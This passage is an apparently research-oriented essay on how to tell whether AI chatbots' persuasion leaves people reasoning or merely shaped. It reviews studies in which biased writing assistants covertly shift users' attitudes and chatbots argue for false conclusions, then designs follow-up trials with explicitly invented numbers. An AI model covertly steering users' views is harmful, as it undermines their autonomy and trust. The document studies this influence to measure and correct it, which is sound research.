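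Warning people that a writing assistant is biased has not stopped it from changing their views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that a biased assistant changed both what people wrote about social media and what they said they thought of it afterwards. Some of the same researchers then tried to prevent this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote short essays while the assistant suggested how to continue. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), attitudes to standardised testing moved by nearly half a point on a 5-point scale in the first experiment. They moved even among the roughly 30 per cent of users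 who accepted none of the suggestions.

The second experiment covered topics such as fracking and the death penalty. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their views.

These people seem unlikely to have weighed the suggestions and found them sound, since most of them thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. In the first experiment, the suggestions also had a stronger effect than the same arguments in a static list, so the arguments can't account for the whole effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had just written, or inferred their attitudes from it. This might also explain why disclosure worked with a chatbot but not with the assistant. People can argue with a chatbot's messages, while the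 assistant's bias ends up in sentences they regard as their own.

A belief may survive disclosure because it is well founded, or only out of inertia. It may collapse because it had poor support, or because the person dislikes being persuaded by an AI and rejects good reasons along with bad ones. Researchers could estimate how much of the drop comes from distrust of AI by giving human and AI persuaders the same instructions, not telling participants which kind they have, and revealing everything at recontact. If the arguments were equally good but belief falls much further among people who learn that their partner was an AI, argument quality probably doesn't explain the difference.

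No researchers seem to have gone back to trial participants months later, disclosed the chatbot's instructions, and asked them to rate their belief again. Costello and colleagues came close within a single session in their conspiracy-promotion experiments, but they didn't ask for a rating between telling people that the AI might have misled them and correcting its claims.

### Changing the evidence

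Researchers can learn more by giving people new reasons to consider than by telling them about the chatbot. Suppose one chatbot has argued Anna's belief in a second gunman down to 20, and another has argued Ben's up to 80. At recontact, both read the best case for a second gunman and the best case against. If people like Anna and people like Ben then give about the same rating, their beliefs depend on the reasons available to them and no longer on which chatbot they got. If the two groups stay far apart, the chatbots are still influencing their beliefs in a way the evidence doesn't explain.

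The researchers should give everyone both cases in random order and wait a few days before the last rating. If people read only the case they hadn't heard, they might drift back simply because they had read it most recently, since a single persuasive message can move people by about 10 points. Even with both cases and a delay, the groups might converge because everyone was swayed by whichever case was better written. The corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments presented just one case, an opposing one, only minutes after the original conversation.

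#### Correcting one claim at a time

A finer test is to correct particular claims and see whether belief falls in proportion to their importance. Imagine that Clara starts at 50 per cent confidence, or odds of 1 to 1, and that a chatbot makes two independent claims. The important one should triple her odds, and the minor one should multiply them by 4/3:

1 × 3 × 4/3 = 4, or 80 per cent confidence

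If Clara reasons from the claims, learning that the minor claim was false should lower her confidence by about 5 points, to 75 per cent (odds of 3). Learning that the important claim was false should lower it by about 23 points, to about 57 per cent (odds of 4/3). If the chatbot's fluency or persistence persuaded her, the two corrections should have about the same effect, which may be none.

The test depends on the difference between the effects of the two corrections rather than the size of either. Finding one false claim is a good reason to trust the chatbot's other claims less, so even a careful person may lose more than 5 points over a trivial error. People also differ in which claim they found important, so the researchers would have to ask them beforehand or have others rate the claims. Costello and colleagues had the correcting model rebut every false claim, so their results can't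 show whether correcting the important ones changed belief more. A new trial could first correct one false claim, chosen at random, and leave the full correction until the end.

#### Asking for reasons weeks later

Researchers could also ask people at recontact why they hold the belief, have them check the reason they give, and then ask them to rate their confidence again. If Anna says that a film shows where the shots came from, and she finds that it doesn't, her confidence should fall. If her confidence stays the same whatever she finds, she isn't relying on that reason, though she may have others.

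Anna's reasons are weaker evidence than her response to checking them, because people forget their reasons and make up new ones. In the firefighter experiment, writing an explanation made the students' beliefs harder to dislodge, so asking Anna for her reasons could strengthen her belief before she checks them. Researchers could reduce this problem by taking the main follow-up rating first and leaving a random half of the participants out of this part. No AI persuasion trial seems to have done any of this weeks after the conversation.

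#### Comparing true with false conclusions

If people weigh reasons well, arguments for true conclusions should, on average, change beliefs more and for longer than arguments for false ones. Costello and colleagues had models argue for both true and false conclusions, and found that arguments for the truth did not consistently change beliefs more, on average, immediately after the conversation. Nobody has compared the effects months later, because the researchers corrected the false beliefs before participants left.

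Even a clear difference in retention between true and false beliefs would be hard to interpret. People are more likely to hear a false belief corrected, in the news or by a friend, so it could fade faster even if they never thought about it. The model may also have made a weaker case for the false belief. Comparing retention only among people who came across nothing relevant after the dialogue would help a little, but those people may differ from the rest in other ways.

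Using questions that nobody can answer yet would avoid the worst of the ethical problem, because nobody would have to spread a known falsehood. A chatbot could be randomly assigned to argue that a particular film will or won't win a prize in three months' time, using only accurate information. Researchers would ask participants for another rating before the result was announced. Over many such questions, the side that turns out to be right should usually have had somewhat better evidence, but the difference may be too small to detect.

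### Judgment without the chatbot

Someone who has learned to assess evidence should do better on cases the chatbot never mentioned. Rani, Danry and colleagues tested this over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, judged them again, then judged new ones without help. They did this at the start, after two weeks and after four. The analysis included 67 of the 105 people who began.

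Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot, but there was no sign of a lasting gain in skill. On the new items that followed each discussion, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, and almost all of the decline came from fake items. On the items they judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (interval −15.3 to +1.7).

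It is less certain whether the chatbot made people worse. The researchers suspect dependence on it or tiredness, but nobody did the same tasks without a chatbot, so they can't distinguish these from ordinary boredom with a repetitive survey. The larger drop came right after the discussions, and people had partly recovered by the next session, which fits tiredness quite well.

The lack of improvement doesn't show that people had followed the chatbot blindly either. Someone can reason well about one case without getting better at judging the next, and spotting a computer-generated picture is a specialised skill. It is more telling that people who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of conversations. But the researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong, so it always argued for the correct answer. If it had sometimes argued for the wrong one, they could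 have seen whether people gave in just as often.

Their analysis of the conversations hints that guiding questions might build skill. Participants tended to be better at spotting fakes before the discussion if the chatbot asked guiding questions (*r* = 0.46), and worse if it gave away the answer at the start (*r* = −0.31). These correlations are exploratory, and the causation may run the other way, since the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who already had something sensible to say.

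As with the spillover in the first GPT-4 experiment, better performance on new cases could come from suspicion alone, so a test has to include real stories as well as fakes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* measured beliefs about later events, but only suspicion of a conspiracy, not the ability to recognise a real one. A lower score could therefore reflect better judgment or just less suspicion.

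#### Intellectual humility

Another approach is to measure how people reason in general. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two conversations with GPT-4.1. In one, participants spent about twelve minutes answering the model's questions about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. They first explained the idea, then applied it to situations, and finally came up with their own examples. The control group chatted with the model for the same length of time about an unrelated topic.

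Humility rose by 0.26 points on a 7-point scale after the reflective conversation and by 0.07 in the control group, an effect of 0.19 points. At 14 days the effect was the same size. That is the basis for the statement that it persisted without detectable decay, but the estimate of the decay is imprecise. The interval allows for a loss of up to 0.09 points, so

lowest plausible retention ≈ (0.187 − 0.091) ÷ 0.187 ≈ 51 per cent

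Individual results also varied a good deal around the average. In the reflective group, 14.5 per cent of people improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5 per cent of the control group.

The main difficulty is that participants rated themselves. The model had instructions to teach awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs. Participants then reported how far they agreed with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." Some may have learned which answers sound humble without learning to reason differently. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge the lack of a behavioural measure and argue, reasonably, that a good one is hard to find because people can be polite or curious for many reasons other than humility.

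The trial is also limited as a test of reflection because the model was meant to make people humbler, so their higher scores could be a result of shaping. A follow-up could partly settle this by giving both groups strong and weak arguments on a new topic. If the reflective group had become better at weighing reasons, the quality of the arguments should affect their views more than it affects the control group's. If they had only become more willing to give way, both kinds of argument should move them further than the control group.

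### Behaviour and approval

Actions are harder to fake than ratings, and AI can affect them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviours, including petition signing, and notes that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond. Behaviour helps show whether a belief is sincere and strong enough to act on, but it reveals little about how the person came to it, since someone shaped by a chatbot may sign a petition as readily as someone who has thought the matter through. The absence of an effect on behaviour is no more informative, because a lasting change in belief may be too small to make anyone act, as with the donations that had returned to normal within months.

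Asking participants whether they approve of how the chatbot tried to persuade them is more useful if researchers also ask people it never tried to persuade. At recontact, participants would reread their own conversation along with the chatbot's instructions, and control participants would read a stranger's. Everyone would then say whether this was an acceptable way to change someone's mind. If participants approve more than controls do, whichever side the chatbot argued, some of that approval is probably a product of the persuasion. However, people may also judge a friendly conversation more kindly because they took part in it. To check for this, researchers could compare participants who changed their minds with those who didn't, though these groups would not be randomly assigned.

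No trial appears to have made this comparison. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single question about satisfaction wouldn't be enough. Nearly 3,000 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers saw them as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, users were less willing to accept the resulting text. A trial should therefore ask people separately about their new belief and about how they came by it.

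Researchers could avoid part of the circularity problem by asking people, weeks before any conversation, which kinds of influence they would accept from an AI, such as one-sided but accurate facts, emotional stories or a hidden aim. Later, raters who don't know those answers would check what the chatbot did. If a participant had said she would never accept a hidden aim but later approved of a chatbot that had one, her approval would look more like a result of the conversation. However, she might also have changed her mind for good reasons, such as finding that the hidden aim was harmless.

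*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) contains questions that could serve as a starting point. Its American and British participants imagined a campaigner or an AI chatbot using persuasion techniques to change their opinion and adapting its arguments to what they said. People may judge a real attempt more strictly or more leniently. Asking such questions shortly before a conversation would put people on their guard, so the survey has to come well in advance and cover other subjects too.

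The table compares the nine measures. Only some bear directly on reflection and shaping, and the last two mainly concern whether people endorse the process.

| Measure | If people reflected | If the chatbot shaped them | What else could explain the result | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the instructions, ask again | Belief falls more where the case was weak | The weakness of the case makes no difference | Inertia, distrust of AI | Before or just after exposure, not months later |
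| Present both sides' best case | Groups argued in opposite directions converge | They stay apart | The better-written case wins | Only one-sided corrections |
| Correct one claim | Belief falls most for important claims | It falls equally or not at all | Lost trust in the whole source | Only all false claims at once |
| Ask for reasons and check them | Belief follows the result | Belief ignores it | Forgotten or invented reasons | Apparently none |
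| Compare true and false conclusions | True ones last better | Both last equally well | Later corrections, weaker arguments | Immediately after only |
| Test judgment on new cases | People tell true from false better | No gain, or general suspicion | Fatigue, a skill too hard to learn quickly | Rani and colleagues |
| Observe behaviour | Belief affects action | Belief affects action | Cost, embarrassment | Petitions, donations |
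| Compare approval with a control group | Similar approval | More approval among the persuaded | Having taken part | Apparently none |
| Record acceptable influence beforehand | The conversation usually fits the person's standards | It may violate them | Hypothetical answers | Imagined encounters only |

### A complete design with invented numbers

One trial can combine several of these measures, as in the following example, whose results are all invented. The belief being tested is that Napoleon was unusually short for his time, which is false but does little harm. Participants start unsure, at 50 on average. A computer assigns them to a chatbot that argues against the claim, a chatbot that argues for it, or a control conversation. Both persuading chatbots may use only accurate facts. The one arguing for the claim mentions Napoleon's nickname, "the little corporal", and his recorded height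 of 5 feet 2 inches, but not that French inches were longer than English ones.

Right after the conversation, the two persuaded groups average 38 and 62 while the control group stays at 50, so the immediate effect is 12 points in each direction. Two months later, the researchers invite everyone back. A random half of each persuaded group reads the chatbot's instructions, rereads the conversation with them in mind, and then rates the claim. The other half rates the claim before learning about the instructions. The control group, still at 50, is the baseline.

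Without disclosure, the averages are now 44 and 56. Each group is 6 points from the control group, so retention is 6 ÷ 12 = 50 per cent on both sides. This would be true whether people had reasoned or not. Three possible results in the groups that read the instructions would have quite different meanings:

| | True side, not told | True side, told | False side, not told | False side, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
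| Belief follows the quality of the case | 50% | 45% | 50% | 20% |
| Belief stays whatever the case | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Belief falls whatever the case | 50% | 15% | 50% | 15% |

The top row favours reflection because people on both sides learned the same thing about their chatbot, but those with the weaker case gave up much more of their belief. On the false side, the average falls from 56 to 52.4, which leaves 2.4 of the original 12 points. On the true side, it moves only from 44 to 44.6.

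The middle row favours shaping, since a second look at a misleading case made no difference. But another explanation is that people might miss the trick with the inches however hard they think. A control group that reads both conversations and rates the arguments could show whether readers can tell the good case from the bad one. If they can't, the design can't distinguish reflection from shaping for this topic.

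In the bottom row, people abandon true and false conclusions alike. This looks like distrust of AI, or of persuasion in general, and it doesn't show whether the belief came from reflection or shaping. Someone may have reasoned well about Napoleon and then dropped the conclusion out of annoyance.

Even the top row shows only that people's beliefs respond to reasons now. Someone who accepted the chatbot's conclusion without thinking might first think about it when rereading the conversation. To test how the belief arose, the researchers would also have to give some people good arguments and others poor arguments for the same side in the first conversation, which would double the number of persuaded groups. If the poor arguments produced just as large a lasting effect, that would be the most direct evidence of shaping.

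#### How many people it would take

The number that separates the top row from the others is the extra loss on the false side. Disclosure costs 3.6 points there and 0.6 on the true side, so the difference is 3.0 points. Suppose that ratings at recontact have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for the first rating. With *n* people in each of the four persuaded groups, the standard error of the difference is

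20 × √(4 ÷ *n*)

The difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. That requires nearly 1,400 people in each of the four groups, or about 5,600. A control group of the same size brings the total to about 7,000. If roughly 69 per cent of people return, as they did in the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have to recruit about 10,000.

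The situation is much worse when little of the effect survives. If retention without disclosure is 15 per cent instead of 50, and disclosure removes the same shares of what is left, every difference shrinks to three tenths of its size. The 3.0 points become 0.9, and the number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11

The four persuaded groups would then need about 62,000 returning participants, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782. So this test is least practical for the belief changes that have been followed longest. Researchers could instead recontact people after two weeks, when more of the effect remains, or have several conversations with each person to make the initial effect larger. But the results would then apply to newer or more rehearsed beliefs, which may not be the ones that last.

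#### What it would be right to do

The design leaves thousands of people with a false belief for two months, so the example uses Napoleon's height rather than vaccines or elections. But people have little at stake in Napoleon's height, and they may reason differently about a theory they have defended for years. Researchers also can't ethically strengthen false beliefs about the most important subjects and then leave them uncorrected.

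Consent helps somewhat, because researchers can warn people that information in the study might be inaccurate, as Costello and colleagues' consent form did, without revealing which way a chatbot will argue. Researchers would also have to correct everyone's false belief in the end, including that of people who ignore the second invitation. Those people would miss a corrective conversation and might not read an email.

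A trial that deliberately lets a false belief persist needs a correction that works. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* found that standard debriefings aren't always effective and are especially likely to fail on partisan content. Full corrections, after which participants had to affirm that the content was false, brought beliefs back to where they had started. It is unclear from the study whether this lasts, so the trial should recontact participants once more to check that the correction has lasted.
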